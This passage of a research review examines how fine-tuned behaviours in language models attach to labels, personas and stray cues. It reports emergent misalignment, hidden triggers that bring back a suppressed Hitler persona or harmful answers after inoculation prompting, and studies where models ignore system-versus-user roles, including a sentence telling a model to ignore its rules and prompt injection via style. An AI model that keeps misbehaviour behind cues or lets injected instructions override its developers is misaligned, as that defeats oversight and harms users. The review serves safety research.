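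In the last two columns of the table, adding stories about aligned AIs throughout pretraining lowered the misaligned rate by 29 points compared with ordinary web text when the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, and by 22 points when the prompt did not mention AI. After post-training, the behaviour hardly depended on whether the prompt mentioned AI. In the Qwen3 study, by contrast, a mistake attributed to Qwen3 became less common when the prompt left out the name. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a plausible explanation is that chat training makes a model act as an AI assistant in every conversation and connects it much less firmly to one product name.

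A new name has the opposite problem, since the model hasn't learned to associate it with anything. Tice and colleagues tested a new name by writing 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by an invented token. When they told the model trained on these stories that it was this character, it chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary web text. But they had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may explain little of the improvement. The stories also worked much less well than the documents written to match the test questions.

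Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, gave a new persona far more material by inserting short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents, each after a token that marked the assistant's voice. Written principles guided the reflections, which were closer to examples of the persona than to descriptions of it. Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining followed the principles better and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding the reflections only near the end brought little improvement on either measure, although those models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers at least as well.

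This seems to conflict with the finding by Tice and colleagues that late documents provide most of the benefit. The difference may come from the tests, since the dilemmas resembled the training text less than the article questions did. In both studies, the model also had to connect what it had learned with the assistant that users meet. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the post-training replies did not match the persona from pretraining. For the company with the playful persona, articles about the persona would probably work best when combined with at least some examples of its replies, because articles alone may teach the model what the persona is like without making it act that way.

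## What the pretrained model must already represent

To learn a conditional behaviour, a model must distinguish prompts that meet the condition from prompts that don't, or the behaviour will leak into the latter. It must also connect new cases with the ones it trained on, or the behaviour won't transfer. Pretraining often supplies both abilities, but an invented persona name starts with no connections, and a model may barely distinguish a condition such as "the user knows more than the question suggests". Fine-tuning must then create what is missing. Several tests of whether it can do so use very small models, because researchers can control all the pretraining data.

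### A map made of distances and angles

Yang and Park studied a missing connection in an experiment with cities, using a setup from Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. A small language model is trained on seven kinds of statement about cities, including distances, angles and areas. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The statements identify each city by a code number and never give its coordinates. To predict them well, the model has to represent roughly where the cities are, and researchers can recover a map of the world from its internal activity.

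For each of Yang and Park's 278 models, a random seed set the starting weights and the order of the data, and the final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Yet after fine-tuning on angles between cities from a single region, the models' accuracy on questions that mixed the Americas with the rest of the world ranged from 7% to 50%.

An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. A model that always gave the most common angle would score about 10%, and the researchers classed a model as generalising only if it scored above 20.5%. Only 62 of the 278 models did, although most of the others had also fitted the training task well, so success in training was a poor predictor of transfer.

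Pretraining loss was little better at predicting which models would score well. Only two of the fifteen models that scored at least 30% on the mixed questions were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as random selection would give. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in the results. Most of the difference between models therefore arose before fine-tuning.

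### Giving a model a better map

To find out whether the internal map was responsible, Yang and Park supplied a correct one. They added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%, although these models still scored 87% on questions of the trained kind. The gain must have come from the geometry, since the shuffled coordinates also gave every city its own marker. (This test used a separate version of the setup, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.)

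The researchers also tried to move a good map from one model to another. They continued pretraining a poor model with an extra loss that pulled its activity towards that of a good model, the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(\theta) = \big\|h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\big\|^2$$

Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the activity after the fifth of the model's six layers. They kept this loss during fine-tuning, and dropping it then removed most of the benefit. For comparison, they trained the same poor models to copy the teacher's output probabilities instead.

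A third kind of model was pretrained on data in which no example related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. It learned two separate maps, with little information about where one lay relative to the other. The table shows accuracy on mixed questions for two poor models and one model with separate maps.

| Treatment | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 | Model with separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
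| Fine-tuning alone | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Copying the teacher's internal activity | 28.0% | 27.1% | 32.0% |

Copying outputs made the poor models more like the teacher on ordinary pretraining text, but their most likely next token already matched the teacher's 81% of the time, and the training raised this only to 83% or 84%. Two models can give nearly the same answers while organising their knowledge differently, and the difference appears only when they are trained on something new. If this holds for chat models, a company that trains a new model on an old model's playful replies may reproduce the replies but not how far the playfulness extends.

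### Regions that never met

None of the 30 fine-tuning runs on models with separate maps passed the 20.5% threshold. Yang and Park then gave such models the missing information by fine-tuning them on all seven original tasks with examples that crossed the two regions. The maps became less sharply separated but didn't merge, and none of the 25 runs afterwards passed the threshold.

This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can fail to make a connection that pretraining left out, even when the data contain it. The network can evidently hold a joint map, since copying the teacher's activity also works by changing the model's weights, but ordinary training on examples didn't find one. The model also had far less time to join the maps than to build them. Pretraining lasted 656,000 steps, compared with about 33,000 for a normal fine-tuning run and roughly twice that for this test. With 25 failures,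 the true success rate could be as high as about 11%.

The poor models managed to fit the training task by reshaping their maps. To prevent this, the researchers penalised changes in each model's fifth-layer activity during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the trained kind of question then varied from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A developer could try a similar penalty when training a behaviour tied to a label. If the model can learn the behaviour only when its internal activity is free to change a lot, the behaviour may transfer poorly even if the model learns it well in training. Nobody has tested this on labels, and too strong a penalty also hurt the good city models.

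Yang and Park repeated part of the work with Pythia, a family of small language models pretrained with several random seeds. They taught the models where invented people lived and which country each city was in, then asked which country a person lived in when the models had never combined the two facts for that person. For the worst of the 160-million-parameter models, copying activity from a late layer of a better model raised accuracy from 22% to 40%. Holding the model to its own original activity at that layer gave only 26%. As before, copying outputs left accuracy close to that of plain fine-tuning. Yang and Park did not repeat the test with separated groups in Pythia, so the evidence that fine-tuning can't join such groups comes only from the earlier city experiments.

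### Adding a new name to an old map

An invented persona name resembles a new city more than a separate continent, because everything around it is already familiar to the model. Park tested this case by placing 100 imaginary cities, collectively called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. The model had already learned all seven tasks for real cities. Park then fine-tuned it on Atlantis examples for one task, mixed with the original data and a small set of examples from all the tasks, and tested whether it could use the new cities in the other six tasks.

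The result depended on the training task. After training on distances, the model could use the Atlantis cities only for distances. After training on angles, its performance on Atlantis improved substantially across the other tasks, even though both datasets were consistent with the same locations. Park also found that including some tasks in a broader fine-tuning mix made the model integrate new cities less well.

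A persona name could behave the same way. If a company introduces its new persona only through cooking questions, the model might connect the name with playful cooking advice or with a playful character, and the developer can't easily tell in advance which kind of example will produce the broader connection. As a partial guide, Park found that transfer between two tasks tended to be stronger if models trained from scratch on each task alone had formed similar maps. No developer could run that comparison for a large chat model, but fine-tuning on one subject and testing on several others is cheap.

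### Facts a model can recall but not build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of the facts an ordinary language model already represents can support new learning. One such fact is that Paris and Munich are both in Europe. The researchers assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe, and fine-tuned the model to give the right animal for some places, without mentioning continents or the rule. They wanted to know whether a model that learned to answer "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

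Here, the condition is being in Europe and the behaviour is answering "crab". Because the assignment is random, no pretrained association between Europe and crabs can help the model, so it can get Munich right consistently only by using what it already knows about which places belong together.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read each fact from the model's activity. They took the activity at the last token of "Paris" and reduced it to 16 numbers, $z$. The classifier, called a linear probe, then computed

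$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

where $\hat p$ gives a probability for each continent. Each continent's score is a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, so the probe can't work out complicated combinations for itself. Pre-linearity is the probe's accuracy on places it hasn't seen, averaged equally over the continents, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the probe is right 85% of the time and that baseline is 20%, pre-linearity is 65 percentage points.

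Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as the one between a company and the city of its headquarters. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the training examples for every relation, so training accuracy again could not predict transfer. Pre-linearity did predict transfer, and its correlation with accuracy on held-out subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model.

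The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation for pre-linearity stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for that ability, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. The result hardly changed in the one model where they repeated every relation with new random assignments. It also hardly changed when they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories.

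The mistakes followed a similar pattern. When a model gave the wrong animal, the researchers converted that animal to the continent it stood for. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the mistakes among subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Fine-tuning seems to build on the structure the probe detects, though the two sets of answers together account for only about a third of the mistakes.

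The study is correlational, since it did not test whether making a fact more readable improves transfer. The injected city map is better evidence of a causal effect, but in a much simpler model. The two studies also suggest that a representation that is well organised overall isn't enough. In the city models, how easily a probe could read the coordinates hardly predicted accuracy on mixed questions. A probe for the answer to the new task predicted it somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.32 after plain fine-tuning and 0.64 when the penalty limited changes to the map.

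A developer can test whether a probe detects the condition that the behaviour is meant to depend on. For example, a developer might plan to train a model to favour users who share its taste in fruit, then test it on films. Before training, the developer could check whether a probe can detect from the original model's activity that two tastes match, since detecting each taste separately wouldn't be enough.

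### Good performance for a group and special treatment of it

To keep a behaviour narrow, a model must also distinguish the cases where it applies from those where it doesn't. Some relevant evidence comes from fairness research. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked why adding training data from a group sometimes improves accuracy for that group and sometimes makes no difference. They fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%.

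One example is a classifier that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Half the images were red and half were green. Leaving one colour out of the fine-tuning data hardly affected accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the digits below 5 sharply reduced accuracy on those digits. Before fine-tuning, the model's activations differed about twice as much between high and low digits as between red and green images. The difference between colours was little more than the difference between two random groups of images.

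Real datasets varied in the same way. With full fine-tuning, increasing a group's share of the training data from none to all raised accuracy on that group by about 13 points for skin images grouped by source, 9 points for online comments that did or didn't mention sexual orientation, and less than half a point for chest X-rays of women and men. Accuracy was generally more sensitive to a group's share of the data when the groups were farther apart in the pretrained model. The correlation between distance and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers trained whole models, and from 0.60 to 0.95 when they fine-tuned two large radiology models.

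To measure the separation, Alloula and colleagues used total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups give to any one set of outcomes, from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ among examples with the same correct answer, then two classifiers trained on different mixes of the groups satisfy

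$$|\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{group}}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{overall}}|$$

as long as both read from the same fixed internal activity. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy is equal, accuracy for either group can differ by at most 4 points.

But accuracy on a group is different from behaviour specific to it. A hospital wants its model to diagnose women and men equally well, whereas a developer tying a behaviour to a label wants the model to act differently when the label is present. If a model represents two groups almost identically, training on men will teach it to diagnose women, but a quirk trained on men will also appear with women. When training changes only the final layer, the gradient for each example is just the model's internal representation of that example, so groups with similar representations also have the overlapping gradients described earlier.

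The definition of total variation distance gives a direct limit on narrowness in this simple case. Let $Z$ be the activity that feeds into the final layer, and let $S$ be the set of activities that lead to the trained behaviour. Then

$$\underbrace{P(Z \in S \mid \text{label})}_{\text{uptake}} - \underbrace{P(Z \in S \mid \text{no label})}_{\text{leakage}} \;\le\; \text{TV}$$

where TV is the distance between the activity with and without the label. If it is 0.1, narrowness can't exceed 10 points, however many contrast examples the developer adds.

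Fine-tuning a chat model usually changes earlier layers too, so training can increase the distance. When the condition is a word in the prompt, such as "playful", the distance in the first layers is close to 1, so the limit is useless there. The limit matters more when the prompt only hints at the condition and the model must first work out whether it holds.

Alloula and colleagues also reduced the separation directly, by about 13%, using an extra loss during pretraining. Sensitivity to the mix of groups fell from 1 point to zero. This is only weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity, because the sensitivity was small to begin with and overall accuracy also fell, from 79% to 74%.

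### Refusing one of two tasks

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested specific behaviour more directly in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. They taught tiny models two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. The prompt didn't name the task, so the model had to infer it from four worked examples. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. For others, 90% of the training examples at the start came from one task, and the mix gradually became even.

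The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task. A tenth of the data showed the other task with its ordinary answers, much like contrast examples for a label. Models with even pretraining often refused the other task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while models with uneven pretraining seldom did. Both groups had learned both tasks and went through the same fine-tuning procedure.

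The explanation seems to be which parts of the model each task used. Disabling the second attention block in the evenly trained models cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both relied on it. In the unevenly trained models, the same change cut accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99% on copying the last. A linear probe could also identify the current task much better in these models. Later refusal training mostly changed the parts a task already used, so when the two tasks shared a part, refusals spread from one to the other.

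This supports the pretraining view, because a difference in pretraining changed the leakage. However, only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models learned both tasks well enough to include, so the comparison was between a selected 22 and all 100 of the others. The wrong refusals were also most common early on, so longer training with contrast examples may partly make up for a poor starting point, as it seems to have done for the model that quoted Voldemort.

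### From small models to chat assistants

The synthetic experiments probably exaggerate how often a large chat model has no connection between two subjects. Its pretraining text relates almost any two familiar subjects somewhere, whereas Yang and Park deliberately kept two regions apart. Fine-tuning has also tied behaviour to arbitrary codes, and to users called Michael, with no sign that the model needed a special representation of them beforehand. When the label is written in the prompt, fine-tuning rarely fails because the model can't distinguish that label from others.

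It is less certain that a pretrained model will have the necessary connections. Park found that training on two or three tasks made different models' maps more alike, which suggests that varied pretraining might make the connections depend much less on chance. But the 278 city models were trained on all seven tasks and still differed greatly in transfer. Ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, identical except for their seeds, scored between 30% and 54% on the two-step questions after the same fine-tuning. It is unknown whether such differences persist in commercial models, because companies rarely pretrain a large model more than once with the same data.

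The results on pre-linearity are the most relevant to chat models, since they come from real language models and were about as strong at 27 billion parameters as at 2 billion. But these models only had to choose one word from a short list. Alloula and colleagues studied binary classifiers and left generative language models to future work. A playful tone can vary by degrees and affects every sentence of a reply, so a probe's accuracy may predict tone less well.

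A fairer test for labels would measure how well a probe can detect each of several dozen conditions, from a persona's name to a user's apparent expertise, in the original model. Researchers could then train the same behaviour under every condition, with the same number of contrast examples, and measure narrowness and transfer on new subjects. If the probe's accuracy predicted both, developers could use little compute to reject a bad condition before training on it.

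## When the model responds to a different cue from the intended label

A model can represent the intended condition well and still learn to respond to something else. In the earlier phone-app example, one of the possible models became playful whenever it saw the line "Platform: mobile", because that line and the playful persona always appeared together in training. The same problem can arise with anything that stays constant across the training data, including text the developer never looks at.

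A simple linear model shows how a constant feature becomes a condition. Suppose the output is $w_0 + w_1 s$ on prompts that contain the feature and $w_0$ on prompts that don't, where $s$ is how strongly the model represents the feature. Both weights start at 0, every training example contains the feature, and the target is 1. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ by $s$ times as much as $w_0$, so training ends at

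$$w_0 = \frac{1}{1+s^2}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{s}{1+s^2}$$

Without the feature, the output is then $1/(1+s^2)$, which is half the target if $s$ is 1 and a fifth of it if $s$ is 2. The behaviour depends partly on the feature even though nothing in the data required this. If the developer adds ordinary examples that lack the feature, with a target of 0, $w_0$ falls to 0 and the behaviour depends on the feature completely. This is what the developer wants if the feature is the intended label, but otherwise the ordinary examples tie the behaviour more tightly to the wrong cue.

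### A system prompt nobody chose

In August 2026, a researcher found a real case by accident. The researcher had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations to serve as a well-behaved control for another experiment. Qwen's software inserts a default system prompt when a developer supplies none: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." All 10,000 examples therefore began with this prompt.

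The researcher asked the model 26 questions with the full default prompt, then again with only its second sentence. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers for three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | With the identity sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first seed | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second seed | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, third seed | 5.36% | 1.68% |

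These rates exclude incoherent answers, which were much more common with the identity sentence (216 of 1,300 for the first seed, compared with 43 without it). Including them lowers that seed's rates to 3.54% and 1.85%, and narrows the gap from 2.91 percentage points to 1.69. The gap also varied by type of question, averaging 0.04 points on eight standard questions about values and similar subjects and 4.19 points on 18 requests for practical advice that the researcher had added.

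The agreement between seeds makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small and nobody has checked it on an independent set of questions. It is also unclear why helpful conversations made the model worse. Some of the older replies in the data may have been mildly harmful, or fine-tuning may have undone some of Qwen's earlier safety training.

The researcher did not test whether the model was responding to the wording of the identity sentence or to the identity itself. If any constant text can become a condition, a meaningless sentence of the same length should have worked equally well, and only close matches should bring out the behaviour. If the model tied the behaviour to being Qwen, a paraphrase or just "You are Qwen" should be enough. The researcher also did not test a prompt with no system message. Every training example also included "You are a helpful assistant", so the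 2% rate without the identity sentence may depend partly on that text.

*Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports a related result for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, using either the default system prompt or an empty one, and tested it with the default prompt in both cases. Training with the empty prompt greatly reduced the misalignment, as measured by a truthfulness test. They concluded that emergent misalignment is entangled with the model's identity.

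The experiment doesn't show that identity is the reason. Removing the prompt from training also made the training and test prompts differ, which could weaken the effect whatever the prompt's content. Commenters questioned whether the reduction was statistically significant, and one had trained the same model with an empty system message and still found emergent misalignment. Another asked for tests with a different identity, with no identity and with paraphrases. The researchers replied that removing the prompt from training also reduced misalignment when they tested without it, and that they expected the prompt's meaning to be largely unimportant. Another model in their study, Seed-OSS-36B, has no default system prompt and still became misaligned, so emergent misalignment doesn't always require an identity prompt.

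### Safeguards that leave a condition behind

A safeguard can look more effective than it is when a model misbehaves only in response to an unintended cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common ways of preventing emergent misalignment. With each one, some models behaved well on general questions but badly when a prompt contained cues from the harmful data.

Mixing in ordinary conversations gave the clearest result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers mainly when asked to format them as a Python string, as described earlier. The rate of harmful answers was 25.0% with that prompt and almost zero without it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 43.3% and at most 2.1%. The linear model predicts this pattern because ordinary examples reduce the part of the behaviour that applies to every prompt but not the part that depends on code-like text.

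On some questions, the rate with the cue peaked at an intermediate amount of harmful data and then fell as the amount increased. A developer who tests only one question could therefore conclude that one mixture is safer than another when the average across questions shows the opposite.

GPT-4o gave far fewer harmful answers when it was trained on ordinary conversations after the insecure code rather than alongside it. After 10,000 such examples, it gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues describe this as ten times the rate without that prompt, but it amounts to only about ten of roughly 2,400 answers, mostly to two of the eight questions. They also cite better evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but that up to 70% of it remained when the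 model worked as an agent.

The remaining safeguard changes the request so that the harmful reply becomes acceptable. In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code seemed almost harmless when users had requested the code for an educational purpose. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with general questions presented as material for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on the insecure code gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. The educational purpose had become a cue for harmful answers, although GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

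### Prompts meant to absorb unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a more deliberate version of the same idea. The developer trains on data that contain an unwanted behaviour but adds a system prompt that asks for it or excuses it. This prompt acts as a label, which the developer leaves out when people use the model and hopes nobody will ever supply. Since the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training should change the model's general character less.

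Dubiński and colleagues applied inoculation to the harmless facts that match Hitler's biography. They trained ten GPT-4.1 models under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, then asked each model its name, using the distinctive formatting from the training data. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt.

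When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models adopted the Hitler persona close to 100% of the time. The persona also returned under prompts that don't look like triggers. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character produced the persona at substantial rates, as did apparently unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

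The team found the same thing in a model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With no system prompt, the model gave no harmful answers to general questions. It gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt, which asked for obviously wrong answers, and 2.4% of the time under a prompt that asked for obvious answers, which is nearly the opposite instruction.

These results suggest that the models had not simply learned the meaning of the inoculation prompt, but similar wording doesn't fully explain the results either. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several ways to predict which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. Similarity in the model's internal activity just before it replies predicted this better than similarity of wording or of text embeddings. The evidence is correlational and covers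 only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. If the finding holds more widely, a developer could look for likely triggers by comparing internal activity instead of guessing from the words.

The choice of inoculation prompt matters a lot. Dubiński and colleagues used an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. The Hitler persona then disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar prompts. Using an invented word does not guarantee that the behaviour will appear only with that word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought out harmful behaviour.

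Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training Claude, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. They tested without the inoculation prompt, so this figure measures how much misalignment remains when the prompt is absent, not whether other prompts could bring it back. Their models also reasoned in text and learned from their own replies, whereas the Hitler and insecure-code models learned from supplied replies without reasoning.

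To see whether these differences matter, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written under the inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were then harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmful answers disappeared under the similar and opposite prompts. Training on a model's own replies also substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

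Training on replies that included reasoning also seemed to help, though most of the improvement may have another cause. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers 18.4% of the time after training on replies that another model had written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on replies with the reasoning included. The rate was 6.3% when the other model reasoned before replying but the researchers removed the reasoning before training.

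Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when pretraining has linked a behaviour more strongly to bad character. They cite Hitler models that claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with harmful-answer rates of up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for wrong trivia answers. These rates measure different behaviours. The inoculated Hitler models gave harmful answers at most 13% of the time, well below the worst result for insecure code. The amount of ordinary data also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the role of pretrained associations.

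### Does the prompt's meaning matter?

A fixed inoculation prompt is also a constant feature of the training data, so it could reduce an unwanted behaviour simply because the test prompt is different, whatever the inoculation prompt means. In 2026, other researchers argued that this effect, which they called conditionalization, confounds many results on inoculation. They repeated and extended seven earlier experiments to look for it.

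One check uses a fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus. If the method works only because the prompt contains a request for the unwanted behaviour, an irrelevant prompt should have no effect. In five of the seven experiments, irrelevant prompts noticeably suppressed at least one trait. In a sixth, which trained a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, they made the traits spread more widely. The seventh experiment was inconclusive.

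The other check replaces the fixed prompt with many rewordings. Suppose the linear model trains on $n$ unrelated prompts equally often, and each has its own feature of strength 1. Every example changes the shared weight $w_0$, but only one in $n$ changes the weight for a given prompt. The output without any of the prompts is then

$$w_0 = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 0.5 for one fixed prompt, 0.91 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. Varying the prompt therefore makes any trait in the data generalise more broadly, including traits the developer wants to keep. But real rewordings share a meaning, so the model can still tie the unwanted behaviour to that meaning, which is the aim of inoculation.

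In one experiment, the training replies were both playful and in French, and the researchers wanted to keep only the French. Training with a fixed prompt that asked for a playful response suppressed both traits at test time. When the prompt was reworded in thousands of ways, most of the French returned and playfulness increased only slightly. The fixed prompt evidently acted as an accidental label for everything in the replies.

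Rewording usually reduced the protection more. It eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiment and removed most of it in one on cheating. This could mean that the protection had come mainly from the fixed wording, but varied prompts may also make it harder for the model to learn the link that inoculation depends on. The researchers acknowledged that their test can't separate these explanations. They believe inoculation accounts for most of the protection when it succeeds, but they couldn't measure how much, and most of their results come from a single run.

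An inoculation prompt can also work because it asks for exactly what the training replies contain and the model already complies. The model then has little left to learn, so it may not learn the wanted behaviour either. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that some inoculation prompts often failed to make the original model behave badly, possibly because it refused. Experiments on inoculation should therefore report what the prompt does before training and compare it with an irrelevant prompt used just as consistently.

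Contrast examples could reduce the range of unintended prompts that trigger the behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes using the inoculation prompt on the problematic examples and a mixture of neutral, unrelated and negated prompts on the clean ones. The training data then includes ordinary replies under the kinds of prompt that brought back the Hitler persona.

### System and user roles

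Chat software marks each message as coming from the system (usually the developer) or from the user. Nearly every chat product relies on the model learning these markers, and developers expect system instructions to take priority. But system messages also come first and usually contain instructions, so a model can fit its training examples using those cues, without learning what the markers mean.

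Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found signs of this in a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to protect system instructions. They gave the model rules about when to refuse, then added a sentence telling it to ignore those rules. The model should have refused if the sentence came from the user, but had much more reason to comply if it came from the developer, who writes the system message. It refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model distinguished the two better, refusing 100% and 74% of the time respectively. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to resist a familiar kind of sentence wherever it appeared.

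The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user message was text to process. The model became much better at keeping to its task when users tried to change it. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its replies stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem and raised success on the hardest of four tests from 33% to 72%.

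The improved model then turned out to rely on position. When the researchers put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main system instruction, success on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the instruction lowered success much less. To isolate the effect of position, they kept the text the same and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. As the instruction's apparent distance from the start increased, the model gradually stopped treating it as privileged.

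Wang and colleagues suspect that position is an easy cue because pretrained models already mark the beginning of a text strongly, whereas role markers are rare in pretraining data. This is plausible and fits the pretraining view, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining. They caution that adding examples to fix each shortcut could mean endlessly searching for the next one. They instead inserted a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages, which gives every token a signal of its role. This raised Llama's success from 33% to 62% on one test, but only from 33% to 37% on another.

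Associations from pretraining may also compete with the role markers. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models two conflicting formatting instructions, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. In one version, the preferred instruction was in the system message and the other was in the user message. In the rest, both were in the user message, attributed to sources of different standing. The table shows how often a reply followed only the preferred instruction.

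| Preferred source | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message, over user message | 10.1% | 20.3% | 42.7% |
| Chief executive, over an intern | 34.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| *Nature*, over a personal blog | 38.1% | 27.6% | 57.6% |
| Majority, over a minority | 47.0% | 53.2% | 61.5% |

All three models gave more weight to social standing than to the system role. Geng and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many examples of people deferring to authority and consensus, while models learn the role markers mostly in later training. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found a matching difference inside Llama-3.1-8B. The directions in its activations that predicted which instruction it would follow in role conflicts were nearly unrelated to those that did so in social conflicts. Opposing influences on the first token of the reply were more common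 in role conflicts, but the model consistently favoured the preferred instruction only in social conflicts.

The comparison in the table isn't entirely fair, because the system instruction was in a separate, earlier message while the social instructions were together in one message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied its position, role and text label across 14 open models and 1.89 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. Putting them in separate messages reduced that rate by 20 to 61 percentage points. The system role may therefore have seemed weaker in the earlier experiment partly because the instructions were split between messages.

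Laddha and colleagues also found large differences between model families. When a developer's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later one in most cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction in 63% and 76% of the conflicts in which they followed either one. OpenAI had trained those models to rank system and developer messages above user messages. This suggests that training can make a message's role matter, although the families also differ in other ways.

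Even in gpt-oss, the role did not always help. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model prioritised a developer's opening instruction less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points. No model showed this drop in formatting tasks, and it may be a side effect of the chat format, which puts tool descriptions beside the system instruction.

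A model can also respond to writing style instead of the marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when style and role markers conflict, a model's internal representation of the role follows the style. A company that describes its playful persona in the system prompt should therefore check that the persona still appears when other instructions come before that description, and that it doesn't appear when a user writes in the style of a system prompt.

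## Methods that keep a behaviour within its label

A developer can't write a contrast example for every persona, paraphrase and stray phrase that might bring out a trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues propose persona-preserving regularization, a penalty that directly protects only the default persona. If their Persona Hierarchy Model is right, protecting that persona should also keep most others roughly as they were.

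### Protecting the default persona

The loss has two parts. The first trains the model on the desired replies under the label, $s_{\text{tr}}$. The second compares the model in training, $M_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $M$, under the default prompt, $s_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log M_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,M_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

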